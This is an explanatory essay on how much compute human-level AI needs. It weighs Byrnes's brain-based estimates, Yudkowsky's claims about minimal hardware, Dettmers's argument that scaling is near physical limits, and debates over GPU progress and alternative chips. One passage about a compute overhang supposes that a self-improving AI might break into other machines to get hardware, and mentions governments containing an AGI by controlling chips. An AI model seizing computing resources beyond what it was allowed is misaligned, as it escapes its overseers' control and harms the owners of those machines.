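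Jacob Cannell, who also writes about brains and AI hardware, argued that training an AGI would take about 1,000 GPUs because of memory. As Byrnes understands him, Cannell thinks that the more compactly a system stores its knowledge, the more calculation it needs to use it. Byrnes replied that if a thought takes 0.3 seconds, a tenth of the cortex does 3 × 10¹² FLOP in that time, while a forward and backward pass through GPT-3, which stores its knowledge compactly, takes a tenth of that. But his GPT-3 figure covers only the forward pass. At six FLOP per parameter, the two passes take about 10¹² FLOP, so GPT-3's advantage shrinks to a factor of three, and it disappears at the lower end of his range for the brain. If one token is anything like one thought, the comparison is still evidence that compact storage doesn't require enormously more calculation.

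### Sparse brains and dense chips

Most synapses in the brain are silent at any given moment, and each neuron connects to only a tiny share of the others. A GPU reaches its top speed only on dense tables, in which few entries are zero. One commenter on Byrnes's post accepted 10¹⁴ spikes through synapses per second as a good estimate but calculated that a GPU would need 10¹⁷ FLOP/s to reproduce them. At most a tenth of the possible connections in the cortex exist, so a dense table of them would need 10¹⁵ entries, most of them zero, and the GPU would have to process the table 100 times a second. The same commenter thought that memory speed alone would require about 100 RTX 4090s.

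Another commenter, an engineer who works on inference chips, counted 68 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each and allowed one byte per connection. That comes to 68 terabytes of memory, which would require 960 of Nvidia's A100 data-center GPUs, and the whole system would cost perhaps $50 million. It would have thousands of times more memory than Byrnes's estimate but would still be small compared with the clusters that AI companies already own.

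Byrnes replies that both calculations are based on one artificial neuron for every real one. If a thought consists of a small set of active neurons, a program could list their serial numbers and skip the rest. Neurons in the cortex also form columns of about 100, and one short piece of code might do the work of a whole column.

Language models give this reply some support. V4-Pro uses only 3% of its parameters for each token, and it runs well on GPUs because those parameters come in large blocks that the chip can treat as dense tables. Most of the thousandfold penalty could disappear if the brain's sparse activity can be regrouped into blocks. But if the scattered pattern of that activity is essential, even a GPU with a high rated speed is poorly suited to running it.

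### Childhood, evolution and the cost of the search

Byrnes bases one estimate of the compute needed to train an AGI on human development. A person takes about 20 years to become a competent engineer, so training would take about 20 times the compute of a year of the adult's work. At 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, 20 years comes to 6 × 10²² FLOP, less than a hundredth of the compute used to pre-train V4-Pro. One RTX 4090 at full speed would need 24 years, but a hundred of them could finish in three months if programmers could divide the work across the cards. Byrnes concludes that people might even train an AGI from scratch on hardware too common to trace.

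The ratio is much higher for language models. Byrnes cites an estimate by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, that training might take several hundred million times as much compute as running the finished system for a comparable period. V4-Pro's ratio is smaller but still far above 20. At 100 tokens a second, one copy would take about 31,000 years to use as much compute as its pre-training did.

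Byrnes has no firm explanation for the difference but mostly attributes it to different algorithms. Carl Shulman, another researcher, suggests that under the Chinchilla formula a network as large as the brain would ideally learn for millions of years, but that early humans died long before that. Byrnes thinks this is partly right but doubts that the formula applies to the cortex, which learns differently from a transformer.

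A newborn's brain is also the product of hundreds of millions of years of evolution, which critics count as an earlier round of training. Byrnes thinks evolution mainly supplied a layout and some settings for a learning algorithm, and that a small team could find these by trial and error. The human genome holds less than a gigabyte of data, so whatever evolution supplied has a short description. But finding a short description can take a very long search, and the size of the genome doesn't show how many failed designs came before it.

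Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, estimated that finding a mind would take far more computation than running it. According to *Moore's Law*, an index page for the blog Astral Codex Ten, she put running the finished program at about 10¹⁶ FLOP/s and training it at around 10³³ FLOP. The training figure is about a hundred million times the compute used to pre-train V4-Pro. If she is right, a modest cluster could run the finished program, but producing it would take far more hardware than people have, unless they found a better way to search for it.

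### Yudkowsky's 1995 home computer

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes a much stronger claim than Byrnes. In an online conversation in late 2021, the AI researcher Richard Ngo asked him how much people could improve AI on existing hardware through better algorithms alone, and mentioned an OpenAI study that had found a 44-fold gain in seven years. Yudkowsky answered that a superintelligence could probably run a human-level mind at human speed on a 286, an Intel chip from 1982. As for what people could achieve, he said it would not surprise him if "human ingenuity asymptoted out at AGI on a home computer from 1995", but he did not know whether getting fairly close would take a hundred years or a thousand.

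With that qualifier, the claim is about the best algorithm people could ever find, not the best they might find in the next few decades. A home computer of 1995 ran roughly 10⁸ instructions a second, about a million times fewer than Byrnes's bound. Byrnes knows of no written argument for the claim, and he finds the part about the 286 hard to believe. Handling live video takes at least a few operations for every pixel of every frame, which is too much for that chip. The chip also cannot address more than 16 megabytes of memory, which he thinks is too little to hold the knowledge needed for a complicated world.

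Yudkowsky rejects estimates based on the brain and does not base his own figure on it. In the conversation with Ngo, he compared compute with electricity, saying that people know how many watts a brain and an AI system each use, and that the two numbers are almost unrelated. This is a strong objection to treating the brain's compute as a forecast of what AGI will need, but a weaker one against Byrnes, who uses the brain only as an upper bound. His bound can still be too low if chips are much worse than neurons at the operations the algorithm requires.

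### Whether language models settled the matter

Yudkowsky had made a similar claim in a debate with the economist Robin Hanson that began in 2008. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later review of their predictions, quotes his rough estimate that a mind about as smart as a person's could run on a 2008 desktop, "or maybe even a desktop computer from 1996". Hanson expected AI to succeed when cheaper hardware let people run old methods on a larger scale.

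The reviewer thinks Hanson turned out to be right. AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the deep learning boom in 2012, used known methods and owed its success mainly to GPUs, which let its designers make it much larger. Between 2012 and 2020, the compute used in training runs doubled every six months. Even start-ups known for frugality now buy machines that would have been the world's most powerful supercomputer in 2008.

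Yudkowsky answers, in a passage the review quotes, that recent results took huge compute because of the researchers' limits, not because of a basic fact about computer science. He also told Ngo that for many years large neural networks did not work, however much hardware they had. The error signals that adjust the weights exploded or died out as they passed back through the layers, so designers could use only a few layers until better ways to set the starting weights appeared around 2006. Ngo doubted that the change was so sudden, since neural networks seemed to him to have improved fairly steadily for decades.

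Yudkowsky's defenders also point out that a trained language model can run on a laptop, which suggests that thinking takes little computing power and only the search for the weights takes a lot. Critics reply that laptop models are much weaker than the leading ones and do not keep learning, whereas Yudkowsky was talking about a human-level mind on far older hardware.

His view has done badly as a forecast of how people would build capable AI. Compute has been central to the progress of the past 14 years, which someone who believed him in 2008 would not have expected. His claim about the least hardware that any algorithm could need remains untested. That claim is also very hard to refute, so the fact that no one has refuted it is weak evidence in its favor.

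### If the view is right

On this view, the compute overhang would already be very large. When Byrnes wrote, Nvidia had sold about 130,000 RTX 4090s, apparently mostly to people with gaming PCs. He estimated that each card could run a human-level mind as soon as someone released the program. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, argued in 2023 that reaching AGI sooner would be safer because it would leave less of an overhang. Byrnes thinks it is too late for that argument because the hardware is already widely available. Even if a human-level mind needed ten times as much computing power as he estimated, that would change little, because anyone could rent eight linked data-center GPUs for under $10 an hour.

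A large overhang could make the rise in capability abrupt. A system that discovered a much better algorithm for itself could run it immediately on the hardware it already had. If it needed more hardware, it would have to buy, rent or break into other machines. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* notes that this takes longer and is easier to see. Yudkowsky expected such a jump to take weeks or hours. Hanson thought AI would improve through many small insights, and in that case developers would use up the overhang gradually.

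If the first AGI barely ran on the largest cluster in the world, its owners would have some time before anyone could run it at home. Byrnes is not convinced that it would be so inefficient, because people do far more experiments on small clusters than on giant ones. A start-up or a university group could well find the new method first, and it would then try to make the method work on the machines it had.

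Limits on hardware would give little protection in such a world. The owners of the biggest clusters would presumably still have the smartest systems, but Byrnes thinks some dangers depend on absolute ability. If a system on a gaming PC can design a pandemic, a smarter system elsewhere will not necessarily stop it. He also does not expect high compute requirements for training to help for long, because the weights would eventually leak and adapting a finished model takes much less compute than training one.

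Yudkowsky told Ngo that governments could perhaps keep an AGI locked up for seven years, while better software cut its hardware needs by a factor of 44, if they controlled all the chips for training neural networks and nobody was tempted to push the AGI to dangerous levels. He thought that after another change as big as deep learning, they would have to control individual GPUs.

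## The view that physical limits will soon stop progress

Tim Dettmers thinks that today's algorithms are already close to the best that hardware allows, and that the hardware has almost stopped improving. Byrnes and Yudkowsky, by contrast, think a better algorithm could make today's hardware more than sufficient. Dettmers is an assistant professor at Carnegie Mellon University and a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, and much of his work is on running large models on cheaper machines. In *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025), he complains that people who discuss AGI forget that computation is physical. He expects scaling to end within a year or two.

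### Moving data costs more than calculating

A computer has to move data to where the calculation happens before it can do the calculation. Smaller transistors make calculation more efficient, but they help much less with moving data, because Dettmers says the resources needed to move it grow with the square of the distance. His example is the cache, a store of data on the chip itself. A processor's caches are all made with the same technology, but the larger ones are slower because their contents lie further from the circuits that need them. Memory now takes up most of a chip's area. Dettmers says a designer could easily fit 10¹⁹ FLOP/s of arithmetic onto one chip, but no memory could supply data fast enough to use it.

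The square law is a simplification. The delay along a bare wire does grow roughly with the square of its length, but designers place amplifiers along long wires, which brings the growth close to linear. Dettmers's broader point is well supported. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, collected the specifications of 102 GPUs released between 2007 and 2025 and fitted a constant growth rate to each feature. Memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read its memory, grew far more slowly than arithmetic:

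| | 16-bit arithmetic | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|
| Growth per chip | 62% a year | 23% a year |
| Time to double | 1.4 years | 3.4 years |
| Growth per dollar, before inflation | 41% a year | 8% a year |
| Time to double | 2 years | 9 years |

These are theoretical top speeds. A program limited mainly by memory speed, such as one that generates text for a single user, has sped up far less on new chips than advertised FLOP/s have increased. HBM, the memory used in AI chips, also makes up a growing share of their component cost, which Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 at 63%, up from 52% in early 2024.

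Dettmers draws a bolder conclusion about software, that the transformer is close to physically optimal. He reasons that it combines the simplest way to calculate on each token with attention, the simplest way to gather distant information, but he doesn't measure how close to optimal it is. Even if he is right about the general design, the amount of arithmetic inside it can vary a great deal. V4-Pro, for example, uses only a small share of its parameters for each token.

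Dettmers sees a similar limit in animals. He says a primate's calorie intake predicts its number of neurons with 99% accuracy. Cooking let humans get more energy from food and support larger brains, but a pregnant woman has to feed two brains at once, and he thinks her gut could not supply enough energy for larger brains. If so, human intelligence is already at a physical limit, and he believes digital computers are close to theirs.

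The comparison is weak. The limit he describes for human brains comes from digestion, which does not constrain a data center. The brain also runs on 20 watts, which suggests that human-level thought needs very little energy. Thermodynamics does set a limit for chips, but an argument about calories is no guide to how close chips are to it.

### Linear progress at exponential cost

Dettmers's next principle is that steady improvement in any field takes exponentially growing resources. One reason is that resources take up physical space, and the more of them people gather in one place, the more they interfere with each other. The other is that most new ideas in a mature field refine older ones and add little, whereas two independent ideas can have a much larger effect together than either has alone. He counts state-space models among the refinements. They keep a running summary of the text instead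 of looking back at every earlier token, but he thinks they address the same problem as attention and so can gain little over it. His main example is physics, where individuals once made major discoveries but experiments costing billions of dollars now mostly rule theories out.

Scaling laws for language models have this shape, since each tenfold increase in compute removes about a third of the reducible error. Dettmers accepts these laws but worries about the cost of following them. In his account, GPUs used to improve exponentially, which offset the exponential demand for compute, so developers got steady progress for roughly linear spending. He says GPUs have stopped improving, so spending now has to grow exponentially.

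Most of the growth in frontier training compute has come from higher spending. Compute has grown fivefold a year and training costs 3.5-fold, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), so cheaper computation can account for only the remaining factor of about 1.4. If computation stopped getting cheaper and budgets kept growing at the same rate, a tenfold increase in compute would take 22 months instead of 17. A halt in chip progress would therefore slow scaling much less than a halt in budget growth.

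### Whether GPUs have stopped improving

Dettmers says GPU performance per dollar peaked around 2018. He attributes the later gains to features that designers can add only once: 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit arithmetic, Tensor Cores, HBM, and a unit that moves data in the background.

Tensor Cores are circuits that only multiply and add matrices, which are tables of numbers. In one clock cycle, the first version multiplied two 4 × 4 matrices and added a third, which takes 64 multiplications and 64 additions. An ordinary core does one of each per cycle. Building matrix multiplication into the hardware is an improvement that designers can make only once, although later versions handle larger matrices.

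A number's length in memory is measured in bits. A 16-bit number can take 65,536 different values, and a 4-bit number only 16. Shorter numbers need smaller circuits and less memory, so halving their length usually doubles a chip's speed. Dettmers has studied which short formats work best and thinks progress will end with 4-bit arithmetic. He expects any further change to improve either speed or memory use only by worsening the other. Del Sozzo and colleagues also find it implausible that numbers can keep getting shorter.

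The dates fit his account poorly. According to the same study, NVIDIA added 16-bit arithmetic and HBM to its data-center GPUs in 2016 and Tensor Cores in 2017, so half the features on his list came before the peak, although his account places them after it. But the study cannot show whether progress stopped in 2018, because it fits a single growth rate to the whole period.

Epoch AI's figures are a better test because they correct for shorter numbers. Epoch AI multiplies each chip's top speed by the length of the numbers it works on, so a new chip that does twice as many operations on numbers half as long gets the same score as the old one. By this measure, the average dollar spent on AI chips bought 49% more performance each year from 2023 to the end of 2025, after inflation, with a plausible range of 36% to 66%. Performance per dollar grew only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled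 in a year as buyers moved to NVIDIA's Blackwell generation.

In the same data, the GB300, a Blackwell chip from 2025, offers about 3.6 times as much corrected performance per dollar as the A100, which came out in 2020, two years after the supposed peak. That is an improvement of roughly 30% a year.

Even the corrected figure may overstate the newest chips' improvement. Del Sozzo and colleagues list the B300, a close relative of the GB300, at 14,000 trillion operations a second in 4-bit arithmetic and 4,500 trillion in 8-bit. Halving the length of the numbers triples this chip's speed, so its corrected score is over 50% higher at 4 bits than at 8. For a developer whose model needs 8-bit numbers, the gain since the A100 would be closer to 2.3 times than 3.6. That would be about 18% a year, which is slow by the industry's past standards but not a halt.

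Lower precision accounts for a modest part of the improvement since 2016. According to Epoch AI, the GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100, released that year, and performs about 200 times as well after correcting for precision. If that figure uses the GB300's 4-bit speed, its fastest, the uncorrected gain over the P100's 16-bit speed is about 800 times, or nearly ten doublings. The move from 16-bit to 4-bit numbers accounts for two of those doublings. Tensor Cores, which the P100 lacked, probably account for several more, so Dettmers is right that a few design changes produced much of the progress.

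Failing to make this correction can badly distort a trend. "Huang's law", named after NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, holds that AI chips improve much faster than ordinary processors did. Del Sozzo and colleagues point out that the law compares 16-bit speeds on older chips with 4-bit speeds on newer ones, which makes progress look nearly twice as fast as they find it to be.

Performance per dollar depends on prices as well as physical limits. Most spending on AI chips goes to NVIDIA, which charges a large margin, so performance per dollar can stall when demand is high even if the chips keep improving. In Epoch AI's data, Google's TPU v6e has two and a half times the GB300's performance per dollar, but the cost used for the TPU is only what Google pays its manufacturers. Prices have also risen since the data ended. The Signal (2026), a newsletter, relayed a report that NVIDIA's Blackwell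 and Vera Rubin systems would cost about 17% more from August 2026.

Vera Rubin, the GPU generation after Blackwell, is a test of Dettmers's statement that the last significant improvement in GPUs had already happened. NVIDIA says it can perform 50,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second, about 3.6 times the B300's 4-bit speed. This is a manufacturer's claim about top speed, and it doesn't account for price or power use.

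A GPU can also get faster by containing more silicon. Single chips have grown close to the largest area that manufacturing equipment can print, so NVIDIA began joining two in one package with Blackwell. Dettmers expects this kind of packaging to keep improving and doesn't count it as meaningful progress, but developers who buy the chips still get the extra speed.

### How much of the hardware sits idle

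Dan Fu, an assistant professor at the University of California, San Diego, answered Dettmers a week later. He also leads the cloud company Together AI's work on kernels, the low-level programs that carry out a model's operations on GPUs. Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarizes his reply, *Yes, AGI Can Happen*. Training runs such as those for DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 4 often reach only about 20% utilization, and inference often stays in single digits. Fu thinks that training in 4-bit arithmetic and designing software and hardware together could deliver the next tenfold improvement.

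In training, better utilization could bring a large but finite gain. Raising utilization from 20% to 40% would equal five months of growth in frontier training compute at the current rate. Perfect utilization, which no real program achieves, would equal a year of growth. Fu's full tenfold gain would equal 17 months, and developers could get it without buying more chips. But they could make this gain only once, as with the features on Dettmers's list.

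Some of the idle time may also result from efficient model design. DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 both use only some of their parameters for each token, which saves arithmetic but makes it harder to keep every chip busy. A model that used all its parameters for every token could raise utilization and still be slower.

For inference, the low figure partly supports Dettmers, since Epoch AI agrees that memory bandwidth is often the limit. In the earlier example of an RTX 4090 running V4-Pro for one user, utilization would be under 5% even with memory bandwidth fully used, so better arithmetic code would not help. Operators can instead serve many users at once or redesign the whole system to move less data.

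Redesign of this kind was still producing gains in 2026. Dylan Patel, who founded the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis, argues in Sequoia Capital's *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis* that designing models, kernels and chips together can combine a series of twofold gains into a hundredfold gain. He notes that DeepSeek shaped its blocks of parameters to suit one generation of NVIDIA chips, and that Google's chips do not run the resulting model well. Software designed this way depends partly on the chip it was written for, so a gain on one kind of hardware may not carry over to another.

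In August 2026 Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) introduced SemiAnalysis's AgentX, which replays recorded coding sessions to test how well hardware serves AI agents, programs that use a model to carry out long tasks with software tools. NVIDIA reports that, with V4-Pro, a rack of 72 linked GB300s handled up to 15 times as much work per megawatt as a server with eight of its older H200s. It puts Vera Rubin's work per megawatt at up to 30 times that of the GB300 rack at 160 tokens a second for each user. Both figures are the manufacturer's best cases. At such a high speed the GB300 rack may serve very few people at once, which would inflate the second ratio.

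Epoch AI's *AI chips*, a more independent source, reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The first number comes from an index that also counts memory and communication between chips, which Dettmers considers the bottleneck. He expects rack-level improvements to run out in 2026 or 2027, so his prediction could still be right, though there was little sign of them running out in 2026.

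Fu also argues that models lag behind hardware. The models on sale in late 2025 had been trained on older chips, while developers were still installing clusters with more than 100,000 of the newest ones. Nesov, a commenter on AI forums, gives a reason for the delay. A developer cannot offer a larger model to all its users until it has enough new hardware to serve them, so it makes sense to use the first machines to train the next model. A plateau among released models would therefore be poor evidence about what the latest chips can do.

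### One or two more years

Dettmers wrote in December 2025 that "we have maybe one, maybe two more years of scaling left", after which he expected further scaling to be physically infeasible. He found the gains of 2025 unimpressive and thought Google's latest Gemini model might mark a plateau.

He also warned that expensive hardware could become a liability if research and better software improved models more than scale did. Two small Chinese developers, Moonshot AI and Z.ai, had come close to the frontier with modest resources, and he preferred one of Moonshot's models to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 for coding. He still considered building data centers reasonable, mainly because the use of finished models was growing.

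The plateau had not appeared by late 2026. A November 2026 update from Epoch AI finds that the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024. Models without that kind of reasoning improved by 6 points a year. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set a record of 166 in September 2026, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164.

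People were also using the systems for harder work. The share of new mathematics preprints that acknowledge AI rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August, and 6% credited it with a substantial contribution to the research. Acknowledgments depend partly on fashion, but such a fast rise would be unlikely if progress had stalled.

This record counts against the idea that capability had already levelled off in 2025. It cannot refute Dettmers's principle that linear progress needs exponential resources, because resources grew exponentially over the same period. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI tripled the power capacity of its data centers in 2024 and again in 2025, which gave it about four times as much computing power each year. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that capital spending by the largest cloud companies has quadrupled since GPT-4 came out in March 2023. The principle predicts a steady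 rise in ECI when spending grows this way, but the straight line is not strong evidence for it, because ECI has no natural unit and the line could curve on a different scale.

The record also doesn't show how much of the improvement came from scaling. In mid-2026 Epoch AI still listed the training run for xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, as the largest known, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Developers may have kept larger runs secret. They may also have improved their models mainly through better methods, more reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. If so, capability could keep rising after single training runs stopped growing, and Dettmers could be wrong about the plateau even if he is right about scaling.

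His longer deadline is December 2027. Whether it holds will depend less on GPU design than on how many chips and how much memory and electricity developers can get. Continued progress after spending stopped growing would be much stronger evidence against him than anything so far.

### AGI that includes physical work

The title of Dettmers's essay claims more than a slowdown. He says true AGI would have to do everything humans can do, including physical work, at a cost that makes economic sense. In his view, specialized machines already outperform general-purpose robots in factories, and many of the remaining tasks, such as sewing sleeves onto T-shirts or unloading a dishwasher, are not worth automating. He says robots improve with data much as language models do, but data from the physical world is too expensive to collect.

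These arguments concern robots and their economics, so they would apply even if chips kept improving for decades. They also leave open whether AI could do all the intellectual work people do. Byrnes would call a system AGI if it could invent new science and technology, but Dettmers's definition would exclude that system if it could not fold laundry.

Dettmers calls superintelligence a fantasy because an AI that redesigned itself would, like human researchers, need more and more resources for each further improvement. He thinks it might fill gaps in what AI can do, but not that it could speed up the testing and manufacture of HBM or find a much better design than the transformer. The growing need for resources is a good reason to doubt that self-improvement could continue without limit, but it doesn't show how far self-improvement could go before slowing down. Dettmers's estimate that little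 room remains depends on his claim that the transformer is nearly optimal, which he doesn't support with measurements.

Dettmers and Fu disagree less about present-day AI than their titles suggest. In their debate on The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), both emphasized practical usefulness and urged people to work with AI agents. Dettmers warned that people who don't use them will be left behind. Fu said agents could now help with GPU kernels, which he considers one of the hardest kinds of programming, if an expert guides them as a manager would guide an intern. Better kernels would reduce the time existing chips sit idle.

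## The view that intelligence needs a particular kind of hardware

Dettmers assumes that AI runs on GPUs and asks how much better they can get. Other writers ask whether GPUs are the right hardware for AI. Some argue that today's chips favor certain methods over others that might be better. A few argue that no digital computer, however large, could match a human mind.

### The hardware lottery

Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, named the milder idea in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020). In her terms, a research idea wins the lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than its rivals. A good idea can also lose and look like a failure for decades.

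Hooker argues that AI researchers learned to treat hardware as something they had to work around because ordinary processors (CPUs) kept getting faster at a predictable rate for so long. A new specialized chip typically cost $30 million to $80 million and took two or three years to develop. By then the next CPUs might have caught up with it, so few companies took the risk. Specialized chips have since become worthwhile, but only if people will use them for more than about three years, so their designers concentrate on methods that already have a market.

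### From backpropagation to two gaming cards

Neural networks are Hooker's main example. In 1986 Geoffrey Hinton, David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams showed that backpropagation worked on networks with several layers. Others had found this method earlier, and developers still use it as the backward pass in training. Hsu (2025) writes in *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code* that neural networks still could not consistently beat other kinds of machine learning for two decades after 1986.

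A CPU of that time handled instructions one after another and fetched its data through a single channel, which made it slow at multiplying matrices. Engineers built parallel machines in the 1980s and 1990s, but designed most of them, including the Connection Machine of 1985, for programs that manipulated logical statements. Chips made for neural networks had too few buyers to survive, while GPUs sold well because people wanted them for video games. GPUs apply the same simple operation to many pixels at once, and matrix multiplication needs the same kind of parallel work. In 2007 Nvidia released CUDA, a system that made it much easier to program its GPUs for other purposes.

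Five years later, Hinton and his students Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever entered an image-recognition contest with the network now called AlexNet. Krizhevsky trained it in his bedroom at his parents' house, on a computer with two Nvidia gaming cards. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* reports that the network had 60 million parameters and took five to six days to learn from 1.2 million labeled photographs. In the contest, each program had five guesses per test photograph. A variant of AlexNet missed the right answer 15.3% of the time, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up.

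The cards influenced the network's design. Each had only 3 gigabytes of memory, too little for the whole network, so the team put half of the neurons on each card and let the halves exchange results only at certain layers.

A rough calculation supports Hooker's claim that hardware held the method back. The two cards had a combined top speed of about 3 × 10¹² FLOP/s. If they sustained a third of that, one training run took about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. A machine that ran a million instructions a second, Moravec's figure for a typical AI program in the 1980s, would have needed about 16,000 years for the same run, and a supercomputer that sustained a billion FLOP/s would have needed about 16 years.

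Most of that gap comes from how much computing power researchers had rather than the kind of chip they used. By 2012 CPUs could train large networks too, but it took many of them. Hooker cites a Google project from that year that used 16,000 CPU cores to learn to recognize cats, and another a year later that did the same job with two CPU cores and four GPUs. Such efficiency matters because research takes many attempts. Krizhevsky spent about a year adjusting and retraining his network, enough time for about 65 full runs in sequence. On hardware ten times slower, he would have had time for six or seven.

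Researchers also lacked data and techniques that AlexNet later used. ImageNet, the collection of photographs that AlexNet learned from, was completed only in 2009. Krizhevsky and colleagues used a simpler formula for each neuron's output, which let a small test network reach the same training error six times faster. They also switched off half the neurons in some layers at random during training, which kept the network from memorizing its examples. Faster parallel chips in 1990 would probably have led to deep learning sooner, but nobody can say by how many years.

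### What today's chips may be holding back

Hooker suspects that another hardware lottery is under way, and gives the capsule network as an example. This is an image recognizer in which small groups of neurons must produce consistent estimates of how an object's parts fit together. Its inventors hoped it would cope better with rotated objects. Its operations run reasonably well on CPUs but very badly on GPUs and TPUs. Barham and Isard (2019), in *Machine Learning Systems are Stuck in a Rut*, attribute this kind of problem to software as well as chips. Programmers get high speed from large, inflexible routines tuned for common operations, so a researcher who needs an uncommon operation has to accept poor performance or write a new routine.

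Scattered sparsity is another candidate. Engineers can often set many of a trained network's weights to zero with little loss of accuracy, but this saves little time on a GPU if the zeros follow no regular pattern. On SIGARCH's computer architecture blog, Amir Yazdanbakhsh and Jan Wassenberg of Google DeepMind cite fast feedforward networks, which replace a large layer with a tree of choices so that each input passes through one short branch instead of the whole layer.

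*Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) gives text diffusion as an example, in which a model drafts a whole passage at once and refines it over several passes. The example seems weak because text diffusion, too, is mostly matrix multiplication, and it works on many tokens at a time, so a chip can do more arithmetic with each weight it fetches.

Hooker admits it is hard to know whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware. Capsule networks may have faded because they were not much better than the alternatives. Researchers can also reshape an idea to fit the machine, as DeepSeek did with V4-Pro's blocks of parameters. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) points out that researchers can influence chip design by writing algorithms for hardware that is not yet common. Google designed its TPUs for neural networks, and Nvidia added Tensor Cores to its GPUs for the same purpose.

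Neural networks may not have succeeded by luck. Brains and GPUs both perform huge numbers of simple operations in parallel, perhaps because physics makes that the most efficient way to compute. If so, a method built from such operations would have succeeded on any efficient machine. This is plausible for parallelism, but less so for dense tables of weights, since the brain's connections are sparse.

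Yazdanbakhsh and Wassenberg also consider the reply, based on Sutton's bitter lesson, that deep learning won fairly because it improved most as computing power grew. But researchers can show that a method scales only if they have hardware that runs it fast, so the lesson is of little use for judging methods that nobody has been able to run at scale.

### Moving a model to another company's chips

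Frontier AI does not depend on one brand of chip. Google trains its Gemini models on its own TPUs. The Decoder's *Anthropic signs multi-gigawatt TPU deal with Google and Broadcom* reports that Anthropic trains Claude on TPUs, Nvidia GPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. Earlier Claude models used only the first two, according to Semafor. AMD says Meta has served the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on AMD GPUs. Huawei has trained a 718-billion-parameter model on its own Ascend chips.

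Switching chips takes work, though. SemiAnalysis judged that Amazon's first Trainium chip could not compete for frontier models because of its weak specifications and poor software. Trainium2 was a large improvement, and Amazon planned to put just under a million of the chips on its largest campus. Anthropic has since committed to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud technology over ten years, for up to 5 gigawatts of capacity. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that the company's filing also describes $800 billion in contracts for TPUs and GPUs.

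Running a model on several kinds of chip also creates more ways for it to go wrong. InfoQ (2025) describes two faults that affected Claude in August and September 2025. A wrong setting on TPU servers corrupted some of the output of three models for several days. A hidden bug in the compiler, the software that translates a program into instructions for the TPU, affected requests to a fourth model for almost two weeks. Anthropic says it holds Claude to strict standards of equivalence on all its hardware, but engineers can't meet those standards until they find such faults.

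Despite their differences, these chips are all the same kind of machine, with large blocks of circuits for multiplying dense matrices, stacks of HBM beside them, and fast links to other chips. They also come from very few factories. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes the leading chips of Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD, while SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make almost all HBM. A new brand does not necessarily change much. Anthropic is helping to design its own inference chip, and Martindale (2026), in *Anthropic co-designing custom AI inference chips to bypass costly Nvidia GPUs*, names Samsung as the reported manufacturer.

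HBM is not strictly necessary. Cerebras makes a chip the size of a dinner plate that keeps weights in on-chip memory, and Gwern's *'AI hardware' directory*, a reading list, includes the company's announcement that Llama 3.1 405B ran at 969 tokens a second. But this chip is also a digital machine built for the arithmetic of neural networks, and TSMC makes it. A developer who lost access to Nvidia's chips could switch to another company's, but one who lost access to all chips of this kind would have to use CPUs, at a far higher cost, or experimental machines.

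### Machines that compute differently

Several groups are building hardware outside this class. The measured results so far come from models much smaller than the frontier ones.

**Neuromorphic chips** imitate neurons. Their circuits have memory close by and stay mostly idle until a signal arrives. In 2025 researchers ran a language model on one such chip, Intel's Loihi 2. The model had 370 million parameters, and V4-Pro has over 4,000 times as many. In preliminary measurements, it produced up to three times as many tokens per second as transformers on a small GPU for portable devices, with half the energy. The researchers had also redesigned the model to avoid matrix multiplication, so the gains may not come from the chip alone.

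Analog chips store each weight as the electrical conductance of a memory cell. A voltage across the cell produces a current proportional to voltage times conductance, and currents on a shared wire add up, so the chip calculates a weighted sum without moving the weights. In 2023 IBM researchers ran a speech recognizer with 45 million weights across five such chips and came close to the accuracy of ordinary software. They measured up to 12.4 trillion operations a second per watt, about four times the advertised 8-bit figure for Nvidia's H100. But analog values are noisy, and small errors can build up from layer to layer.

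**Optical chips** do part of the arithmetic with light. In 2025 the company Lightmatter reported that its processor ran standard language and image models with nearly the accuracy of electronic chips. It performed 65.5 trillion 16-bit operations a second on about 80 watts. That is about 0.8 trillion per watt, less than the 1.4 trillion Nvidia advertises for its 2022 electronic chip, the H100.

**Quantum computers** use quantum states that can represent combinations of many values. Google reported in 2025 that its Willow chip completed a physics calculation about 13,000 times faster than a leading supercomputer could. No one has made a comparable measurement for training or running a large AI model.

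### Any computer can run any program

Even if one of these machines became far better than a GPU, it would not be indispensable. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that one general-purpose machine can imitate any other machine that follows definite rules, given a description of that machine and enough memory and time. Computer scientists call this universality.

A hobbyist demonstrated the idea in 2026. The same Gwern directory lists a transformer with 25,000 parameters that runs on a Commodore 64, a home computer from 1982. With enough extra storage, the computer could in principle run V4-Pro too, but at 10,000 multiplications a second, it would take about two months to produce one token.

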